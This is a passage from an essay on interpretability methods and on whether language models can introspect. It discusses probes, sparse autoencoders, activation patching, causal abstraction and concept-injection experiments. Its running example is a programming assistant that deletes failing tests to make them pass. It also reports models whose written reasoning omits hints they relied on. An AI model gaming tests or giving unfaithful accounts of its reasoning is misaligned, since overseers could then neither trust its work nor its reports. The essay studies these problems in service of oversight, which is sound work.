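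But the experimenters caused that error themselves. A more convincing test would be to find games in which the model chooses an illegal move on its own, and check whether the probe shows a mistaken board on which that move would be legal. If the probe shows the correct board instead, the mistake must come from somewhere else.

Li and colleagues needed a non-linear probe, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a linear one. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that a linear probe works if it labels each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. The information was already in a simple form, but the first team hadn't tried the labels that would reveal it. When a probe fails, it may be because the researchers chose the wrong concept to look for.

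### Looking for truth

A probe that detected which sentences a model takes to be true would be much more useful than one for Othello boards. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two ways to build such a probe. The first was to train it on statements about topics such as cities and companies, each labelled true or false. These probes did well on new statements of the same kind but badly when the researchers inserted "not". If a probe classifies "Paris is the capital of France" as true, it should classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as false.

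The second method, from Collin Burns and colleagues, doesn't need labels. It looks for a number that behaves like a probability, so that the values for a statement and its negation add up to 1 and one of them is close to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that truth isn't the only property that behaves like this. If most people accept a statement, they mostly reject its negation, so a probe for popular opinion would meet both conditions too.

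Work published in 2024 by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler suggests why negation caused so much trouble. They found two relevant directions in the activations of several language models. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", while the other reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on plain statements can't tell the two apart and learns a mixture, which we can write as

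reading = truth × (g + polarity × q)

The probe's score is g × truth + q × truth × polarity, where truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, polarity is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and g and q are the strengths of the two directions. With g = 1 and q = 2, a true plain statement scores 3 and a false one −3, but a true negated statement scores −1 and a false one +1, so the probe misclassifies every negated statement. Training on both kinds of statement largely solves this particular problem.

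Finding a general direction that separates true statements from false ones doesn't show that the direction represents truth to the model. In 2025 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that, to count as such a representation, a state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model. Training a probe on factual labels can also hide what the model represents. If a model has learned the misconception that bats are blind, a probe that read its state perfectly would mark "bats are blind" as true. Ordinary training counts this as an error and adjusts the probe to avoid it, so a probe that matches the facts more closely may reveal less about the model's mistakes.

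### Features in networks that have learned nothing

With sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance, but they still have to check whether the features make sense. In one method, a language model describes a feature from examples of text that activate it. A language model then reads the description and new passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words activate the feature. A high accuracy score means the description fits.

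In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this score on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations of the original and randomized models, using 100 million word fragments for each autoencoder. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were often similar in the other models. Scores fell close to the level of guessing only when the same word received different random numbers each time it appeared.

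The random networks' features are easy to describe because they tend to respond to single words, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations whenever it appears, so an autoencoder can learn to pick that word out. The feature carries information about the word, but the random network does nothing useful with it. In Harding's terms, the score tests whether a feature carries information, but not whether the network uses that information.

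Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different words activated each autoencoder feature. The trained models' features became less tied to single words in later layers, while the random models' features did not. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. In another study, autoencoders extracted much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Autoencoders can therefore detect what a network has learned, but a high average score doesn't establish that they have done so.

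In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested partly random autoencoders on ordinary trained models. In one version, they chose the directions that represent the autoencoder's features at random, kept them fixed, and let the autoencoder learn only when to activate each feature. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted changes to the model, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

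The comparison is a little less damaging than it looks, because the random versions could still learn a lot. One version could change each direction as long as its similarity to the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction that started at a right angle to a real feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. The version with fixed directions could still learn which inputs should activate each feature, which is what the interpretability score measures.

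The same researchers' test on artificial data is harder to dispute because they knew the correct features. They created 3,200 features and encoded them in lists of only 100 numbers, with about 20 features active in each list. Three of the four autoencoder designs rebuilt the lists fairly well, accounting for about two-thirds of the variation, but found almost none of the features; one found only 3. The fourth design found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, the fourth design found only 43%, and the others found 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore summarize a network's activations accurately using features that aren't there. It may also miss rare features, which could include the ones that matter most for safety.

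### Changing the output by an unusual route

Interventions test more directly whether a model uses information. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. They can also use a method called *distributed alignment search* to find a direction in the activations that has the right effect. If copying only the part of the state along that direction makes the model answer as if it had received the other input, this suggests, but does not prove, that the model represents the difference there.

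A tiny network shows how this can go wrong. Of its three internal numbers, A and C are copies of the input and B is always 0. The output is 2B + C, which equals the input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and on 5, and copy from the second run into the first only what lies along the direction halfway between A and B. A differs by 4 between the runs and B by 0, so this adds the average difference, 2, to both.

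| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the change | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is now 5, as if the input had been 5. A probe could also read the input perfectly from this direction, because A + B always equals the input in normal use. But normally A doesn't affect the output and B never changes, so the input affects the output only through C, which the intervention left unchanged.

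Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and report a case in a real language model. The model had to identify which of two people received something. The direction they found had two components. One distinguished the two kinds of sentence well but did not affect later layers. The other affected later layers but was much worse at distinguishing the sentences. Together, the components activated what the researchers call a dormant pathway.

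Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue, among other things, that directions found this way still let researchers predict and control what the model does. That is a good defence if the aim is control, and the direction between A and B does control the tiny network's output. But the argument doesn't support the claim that the network normally uses that direction to represent its input.

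A simple check for the tiny network is to copy A and B in full. A becomes 5, B stays at 0, and the output stays at 1, so copying the direction alone has more effect than copying everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest would push the output the other way. Here the direction between A and B adds 4 to the output, and the remaining difference would take 4 away.

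This is common. On a standard set of tests, the trained directions typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training goal, which rewards any direction that produces a larger change. In the tiny network, a search over all three numbers would find a direction that moves the output by about 8.3, although copying the entire state moves it by only 4. When they trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole state, instead of to produce the largest possible effect, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect alongside any trained one. This precaution takes little extra work, but it can't show by itself what a direction represents.

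### Matching a network to an algorithm

An explanation of a network has to show how the network combines its representations, as well as what they are. *Causal abstraction* tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers match each step of the algorithm to some part of the network's state and check whether changing one has the same effect as changing the other.

In one task, a network sees two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, and compares the results. Given A, A, B, C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". Given D, E, F, F, the left pair doesn't match. If we copy that left-pair result into the first calculation, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer becomes "yes". If the network follows this algorithm, copying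 the corresponding part of its state from the second run into the first should also change its answer to "yes". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The part of a network that matches a step in an algorithm can be spread across many neurons. To find it, researchers first apply a reversible function, or *alignment map*, to the network's state, and then look for the algorithm's steps in the result. Most use a linear map, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the neurons' values. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function, and Sutter and colleagues proved that this makes causal abstraction trivial, because under five assumptions any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different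 states in every layer, and that changing the state of any one layer can make the network produce any possible output.

Because no layer loses any information about the input, an unrestricted map can recover the inputs the researchers used and compute what the algorithm would answer after the change. It can then output a state that makes the rest of the network give that answer. The network then seems to follow the algorithm, although it was the map that computed the answer.

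One of the theorem's assumptions is that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover networks with random weights. But Sutter and colleagues got similar results with those. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna", and the algorithm checks which name is repeated. With a complex enough map, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of tests. Two small trained models that never learned the task matched it well too. With a linear map, the largest model they tested came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained.

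Allowing only linear maps looks reasonable at present, but it may not be enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable of this kind non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do. If a future model stored something important non-linearly, researchers who allowed only linear maps would miss it. Linear maps can also perform part of the computation themselves, since they sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

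Testing a map on unfamiliar cases is another safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly with names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that had found a general mechanism for tracking repeated names should have worked on new ones too. This test seems the better safeguard because it doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand how complicated a representation may be. It works only if the new cases are different enough, because a map that hasn't found a general mechanism can still learn patterns that carry over to very similar examples.

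### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

More than one explanation may pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

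The network was small enough for the researchers to count the possible explanations. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers when run on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label every neuron with a logical operation that fitted its activations, or about 45,500 in total. They also took two of 56 possible algorithms and searched for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

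The problem got worse with more neurons. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell when a network had to learn multiple operations at once (up to four), presumably because it had less spare capacity.

The 45,500 figure probably overstates the difficulty. The full network may not rely on a circuit just because that circuit can do the job. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise the researchers added, so many different labels can fit. The 159 matches are more worrying because they passed intervention tests. But Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different places. If one neuron passes a result to another in the next layer, researchers could intervene on it at either neuron, and both explanations would be correct.

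In the remaining cases, different algorithms fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that this doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict or control the network. Another reply is that a network can have several correct descriptions. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a single network may contain several kinds of representation in several formats. One researcher might describe how a language model handles individual words and another how it follows a story, without contradicting each other. But this reply doesn't resolve the XOR case, because both algorithms are meant to explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail.

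Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either, since many of the explanations were about equally simple. A better approach is to look for an intervention that would have different effects under the two algorithms. If only one requires a step that checks whether both inputs are 1, changing the state that supposedly holds the result of that step may distinguish them. If no possible test can distinguish them, they are like Quine's rival translations, and researchers should claim only what the remaining explanations have in common. For example, they might be able to say that the network compares its inputs, but not which comparison it makes first.

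### Evidence that would justify the claim

To show that the programming assistant represents that its user would object to deleting a test, researchers could start by training a probe on conversations about deleted tests. The probe should also work on other kinds of request, such as overwriting a backup, and do clearly better than the same probe on a copy of the assistant with random weights. The researchers would also need cases that separate the user's objection from things that usually go with it, such as risk. For example, the user might have asked for a risky change, or a harmless one might annoy her.

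They would then copy the state from a task where the user doesn't mind the change into one where she does. The assistant should become less likely to ask permission or warn her about the change, but no worse at programming. Several behaviours should change in ways that make sense together, because a direction that only makes the assistant delete more tests could be working through an unusual mechanism. Copying the whole state would show how large an effect to expect.

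Finally, they would look for cases where the assistant is wrong about the user. For example, she may have written, in an odd way, that she is happy for the test to be removed, and the assistant may have misread this and asked for permission anyway. The probe should then read "would object", matching the assistant's mistake rather than what the user wants. If it reads "wouldn't object", it is probably picking up information about the user that the assistant isn't using.

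The Othello experiments come closest to this standard. Anyone can work out the correct board from the list of moves, so it is easy to tell when the model has the board wrong. To count the assistant's mistakes, researchers would first have to establish what a user would have objected to, which is much harder.

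## Can language models report their own internal states?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model does two calculations at once. One estimates that the answer is around 92, and the other finds the exact last digit, 5, from 6 plus 9. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

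Children learn to add this way, and the model's training data probably included many explanations like it. The model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave the explanation most people would expect. The mistake is hard to catch because carrying the 1 also gives 95. The researchers knew the explanation was false only because they had traced the model's computation.

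### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning a model writes out before answering gives its real reasons. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

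Miles Turpin and colleagues had found something similar in 2023, in an experiment like the one with the stockings. They showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions too, but gave other reasons for the choice and didn't mention the pattern.

We should expect models to omit the most from their written reasoning when they could have answered without writing it out. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but when a problem is too hard to solve in one pass, the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so someone who reads them sees part of the computation. The figures above therefore don't mean that most written reasoning is false.

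The results also don't show that models have no access to their own states. A model might be able to report what it is currently representing without being able to explain its answers, just as the shoppers knew which stockings they preferred but not why.

### When a report counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four criteria for deciding whether a model's description of its own state counts as introspection.

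- *Accuracy:* the description is true. The model's account of its addition fails this test.
- *Grounding:* the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer (the usual type of network for language models) is right, but it may say so only because its developers trained it to.
- *Internality:* the state influences the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. If researchers make a model obsessed with some topic, it may notice after a few sentences, but so would any reader.
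- *Metacognitive representation:* the model represents the fact that it is in the state before it reports it.

Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with an example. Researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model naturally begins "I am thinking about", and the tendency makes the next word "love". The sentence is true and the stimulation caused it, but the model had registered nothing about its own state before it finished the sentence.

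In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a less demanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Siyuan Song and colleagues think this is too weak. They require the model to learn about its state by a process more reliable than any that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

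The definitions differ on whether a model introspects when it guesses its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A high temperature makes the model's text wilder, so it can guess that the setting is high by reading what it has just written. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal example of introspection, because the temperature caused the wild text and the text caused the correct guess. Song and colleagues reject it, because another model could read the same text and make the same guess. The guess also fails Lindsey's internality test.

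The stricter view seems better for anyone who hopes to learn about a model by asking it, because an outsider learns nothing new from a report they could have worked out just as easily themselves. But Song's definition oddly implies that a model would stop introspecting, without having changed at all, if outsiders found an easier way to work out the same fact. It is simpler to call a report introspective if the state it describes causes it and the model doesn't infer it from its own outward behaviour. Whether the report is more reliable than an outsider's guess is a separate question.

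### Predicting oneself

One way to look for private knowledge is to compare how well a model and an outsider predict what the model will do. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions about how they would behave in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked it the same questions. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests that it was using something besides the record of its behaviour. It did badly when the prediction concerned a long piece of writing, such as a story, and the training didn't help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of itself. (The logical limits on self-prediction don't matter here, because making the predictions didn't change the behaviour.)

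In 2025, Song and colleagues suggested another explanation, that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and each model resembles itself most. They tested this by asking models about language, for example whether a sentence was grammatical, and comparing the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, note that this work found failures in some smaller models, so larger ones may do better.

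The explanation by similarity is plausible. A woman can predict what her identical twin will order in a restaurant by imagining what she would order herself. She may do this better than a stranger who has studied the twin's past orders, but she isn't introspecting on her sister. Similarly, a model could predict its own behavior in a hypothetical situation by running part of the computation it would run there. This would give it an advantage over most outsiders without requiring it to represent any of its own states.

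Predictions based on imagining a situation should be least useful when the situation doesn't favour either choice. In tests by Rudolf Laine and colleagues, which Lindsey describes, models predicted their own outputs fairly well. But they did only slightly better than chance when they had to predict which of two equally applicable decision rules they would follow.

Some models can describe tendencies that nobody has described to them. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices by giving each feature of an option a randomly chosen weight. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices.

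The weights were random, so an outsider could not have guessed them from general knowledge. But the models may have learned facts about themselves during training and recalled them later, as someone may know she is impatient without noticing when she is being impatient. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their result is good evidence of self-knowledge, but weaker evidence that the models were monitoring their decisions as they made them.

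*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, but that performance on one task didn't carry over straightforwardly to others.

### When the question gives the answer away

Other experiments test whether models can report their activations rather than their behaviour. Li Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's activations along a chosen direction while it read short descriptions of actions. They labelled each description "high" or "low" based on the measurement, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones, which it did much better than chance.

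Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the model was labelling the text without using its activations. If the direction separates moral actions from immoral ones, for example, the model only has to identify which descriptions are about wrongdoing. To test this, they trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that its direction no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The direction was still a property of the activations, so a model that could observe them should have been able to do the task. Instead, accuracy fell almost to the level the model would reach by always giving the more common label.

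They found a similar problem in a test of whether models can detect when a false statement in the prompt, such as "the capital of France is Rome", conflicts with what they have learned. The original researchers sorted such cases into three groups according to which belief was stronger inside the model, and asked the model to identify the group. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B got 46% right. A simple linear classifier given only the representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50%. If two words are enough to do this well, the model's success doesn't show that it consulted its beliefs.

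### Putting a thought into a model

Lindsey avoids this problem with *concept injection*, which changes the model's internal state without changing the text it reads. Injecting "bread", for example, takes four steps.

1. She asks the model to tell her about bread and records its activations just before it answers. She subtracts its average activations for other words, leaving a pattern *v* that stands for bread.
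2. She tells the model that she can inject thoughts into its activations, and that she will do so on some trials.
3. She asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Meanwhile, she adds the pattern to the activations *h* at one layer, so that they become *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
4. She counts the trial as a success if the model says it detects something before it has mentioned bread, and then names bread or something close to it.

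The timing of the report matters because a strong injection makes a model talk about bread whether or not it can detect the injection. If the model talked about bread before reporting an injected thought about it, it could have inferred the thought from its own words.

Lindsey tested 50 randomly chosen words and found that Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Because it comes from the best settings, this figure somewhat overstates the model's typical performance. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

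Lindsey also checked whether the injection made the model more likely to say yes to any question. It didn't increase the number of yeses to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model might also have said yes because that let it talk about bread, so he invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of trials. But it did much worse when he didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that case, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

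Even a successful answer may be partly invented. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought, taken from text in capital letters, as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. The experiment confirms that the model detected something and connected it with loudness, but nobody can check the rest of the description.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people defended choices they hadn't made. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. He then repeated the trial, but injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the forced answer. Now the model often said it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect.

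This suggests that the model's report of what it intended depends partly on activations from before it responded, not only on rereading the conversation. The report therefore has the kind of internal cause that introspection requires, but it is false because Lindsey had altered those activations. The model's explanation of how "bread" came to mind is a confabulation in the same sense as the explanations people gave for the switched photographs.

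### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model both detects an injection and names the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald studied detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections, among answers coherent enough to judge. Its best naming rate at any layer was 13.9%. Llama's best rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming.

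The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. If they could partly make out the injected concept, we would expect related wrong guesses, such as "cake" for "bread", to be more common than unrelated ones, such as "apple" for "betrayal".

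Correct guesses also came later, between 15 and 43 words into Qwen's answer on average, depending on the layer, while wrong guesses usually came about 12 words in. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection as soon as the question ended. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is odd without identifying what it is. The continuing injection then makes them more likely to talk about bread, and they sometimes say "bread" before they have settled on "apple".

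Lederman and Mahowald compare models' reports of injected thoughts with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal that something has happened comes with an invented story about its content. The comparison is good, but part of the detection rate probably comes from the injection making the model more agreeable. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that a *different* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so agreeableness doesn't explain the whole detection rate. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 such trials with Qwen, too few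 to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

### Asking after the injection has stopped

In these experiments, the injection usually continued while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed and uses them when it continues. With the injection removed, the model could detect it only from these stored results.

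When Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was asked whether it had noticed an injection, the probability that its next word would be "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone who asked would conclude that it had noticed nothing. But when the prompt also included a document explaining how such models could access their earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without.

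The researchers also worked out which answer was most likely at each layer by treating that layer's activations as if they were the network's final output. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% late in the network, but the last two or three layers lowered it again. An observer who looked inside the model could therefore find evidence of the injection that did not show in the model's answer.

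The observer could also learn more about which concept had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to choose from a numbered list, reading its choice from a late layer. By the previous section's measure of information, the choice carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about the injected concept. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". These results seem to conflict with the claim that models don't know what they have detected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of the injection may persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results can't rule this out.

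The results depend heavily on wording, so a single question is a poor test of what a model can report. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed salient worked better than describing the injection correctly. Telling the model, wrongly, that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so it apparently couldn't identify what they had done to it. The explanatory document that helped Qwen reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance.

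### How training affects the answer

Part of the reason seems to be how developers train models that have already learned to predict text. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested different versions of the open model Gemma 3 27B.

| Version | Says it detects a thought after an injection | Says so without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Before this later training | About 40% | 42.3% |
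| After it | 10.8% | 0% |
| After it, with the pattern behind refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version outputs "yes" more often than the second, but it does so equally often whether or not a thought has been injected, so its answers don't show whether one was. Experiments with another model, OLMo, suggest that the ability to detect injected thoughts comes from *preference training*, in which a model is trained on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Training OLMo to imitate good answers wasn't enough. It isn't clear why preference training has this effect, since none of the pairs were about injected thoughts.

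The third row suggests that the model detects many injections that it doesn't report. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and this may also teach them to deny detecting an injection. Removing the activation pattern associated with refusals makes this denial less likely, but also causes a few false alarms. Training can change a model's answers without removing the underlying signal, so neither a confident denial nor a confident claim is much evidence on its own.

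Macar and colleagues also traced how injecting a concept changes the model's answer. One group of features promotes "no" by default. The injection activates other features that suppress this group, making "yes" more likely. These other features vary by concept, but they suppress the same group. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits the finding that models often detect an injection without being able to name the concept.

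*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) found a similar division in a simpler task. The researchers gave models a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the position or answer "none", and only its first output counted, so it couldn't infer the answer from its own writing. Three small open models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The study used only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so these rates don't apply to concepts in general.

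The researchers then looked for the *attention heads* responsible, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They found 32 heads in the middle layers that affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two later heads that affected which position it reported. In one test, they gave the two groups activations from runs with injections at different positions, such as word 3 for the middle-layer heads and word 7 for the later heads. The models reported the later heads' position ("7" in this example) in about 38% to 40% of trials and the other position ("3") in no more than 5%. When the researchers instead set the middle-layer heads to their normal activations, the models often answered "none", even though the later heads still had information about the position.

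### Introspection or an alarm

Singh and colleagues argue that a model could detect injections without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large. Its reports would be accurate and its internal state would cause them, but it would only be checking the size of its activations.

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on the same trials in which a thought had been injected, so his results can't show whether the model detected the injection or only that its state was unusual. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used the prompt, rather than a change to the model's activations, to push it towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases.

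This is good evidence that the models couldn't tell where the unusual state had come from, but weaker evidence that they weren't aware of it. Lindsey makes the bread pattern from activations produced by a request about bread, so a prompt about bread and injecting the bread pattern may leave a model in much the same state. Similarly, a person with a tune stuck in her head knows it is there, even though she may not know whether she heard it in a shop or remembered it by herself.

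Zou and colleagues also tested the idea of a general alarm by injecting random patterns as strong as their concepts. An alarm that responds to any large disturbance should have gone off, but the models reported a position no more often than they did without an injection, apart from a negligible difference in one model. The researchers conclude that the mechanism responds to the content of the injection. But it could still be an alarm that responds to any meaningful pattern without distinguishing one from another. Lindsey had found that random patterns were harder, but not impossible, to notice. At a higher strength, Opus 4.1 noticed 9 out of 100.

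Zou and colleagues also argue that anomaly detection is compatible with introspection, since detecting an anomaly could be the first step in reporting one's state. This seems right. If an internal state causes a model to report that something is odd, and the model hasn't inferred this from its own writing, the report is introspective in a minimal sense. Researchers still disagree about what else models can report. Carruthers, who thinks people know their own thoughts by interpreting themselves, could accept a minimal signal of this kind and still say that everything else is interpretation.

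Some experiments could show whether models can report more than that something in their internal states is unusual. Researchers could choose two concepts that fit a conversation equally well, such as bread and eggs in a conversation about breakfast, and inject one of them. A mechanism that only detects unusual states should either miss the injection or give no reason to choose between the concepts, but a model that can observe its own states should be able to say which is more active. The model should answer with a number from a shuffled list, so that being more likely to say "bread" doesn't automatically produce the right answer. Researchers could also inject both concepts and test whether the model's answers change with their relative strengths.

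Singh and colleagues also want evidence of a separate process inside the model that represents its other states. If there is one, disabling it should stop the model from reporting an injected concept, while the concept still influences what the model writes. The work on attention heads is a start. But this test isn't enough by itself, because a process that only distinguishes normal states from abnormal ones could also pass it. The process would have to distinguish many different states.

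According to Zou and colleagues, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and others studied which internal representations a model can put into words at all. Its title describes these representations as forming a "global workspace", a term from psychology for a limited set of contents that many parts of the mind can use at once. If only some representations belong to this set, a model could honestly report everything it can put into words and still leave out whatever else is affecting its behaviour.

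The states that matter most to an observer may not register as anomalies in the model. Suppose that training has given a programming assistant the goal of making tests pass by any means. The goal is a normal part of how the assistant works, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would not flag it. The models that described themselves as risk-seeking are closer to what the observer needs, because they reported a tendency they had acquired in training. Lindsey suggests extending concept injection from single concepts to whole statements, tendencies and preferences. A good experiment would be to change the strength of the assistant's goal and, without telling it about the change, ask what it is trying to do.

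## Does explaining an agent give mastery over it?

Suppose researchers find the state behind the programming assistant's goal of making tests pass by any means. They can explain why it deletes failing tests, but they may not know whether changing that state would stop the deletions or what else it would do. In that case, they have an explanation but not yet mastery. Ananny and Crawford warned against assuming that whoever can see into a system can also govern it. The assumption has a long history, and there are good reasons for it.

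### Knowing causes and making things

Francis Bacon wrote in his *Novum Organum* (1620) that human knowledge and human power "meet in one", because someone who doesn't know a cause can't produce its effect. This isn't literally true, since people brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing about yeast. The claim is more plausible for unfamiliar problems. A brewer whose beer kept going sour had little idea what to change until Louis Pasteur showed that microbes were spoiling it.

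Giambattista Vico, a philosopher in Naples, argued in 1710 that people can fully know only what they have made. In his view, God understands nature because he made it, and people understand geometry because they construct its figures. Vico later said the same about laws and institutions. We don't understand neural networks very well, although Vico's view suggests we should, because we made them. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) explains why we don't. Programmers choose the layers and the learning algorithm, but training produces the structure that performs the task, as with the pollen network. Vico could reply that the programmers made only the training procedure, just as a gardener who plants a tree doesn't make its cells. That would save his principle, but the principle would then give us no special knowledge of trained networks.

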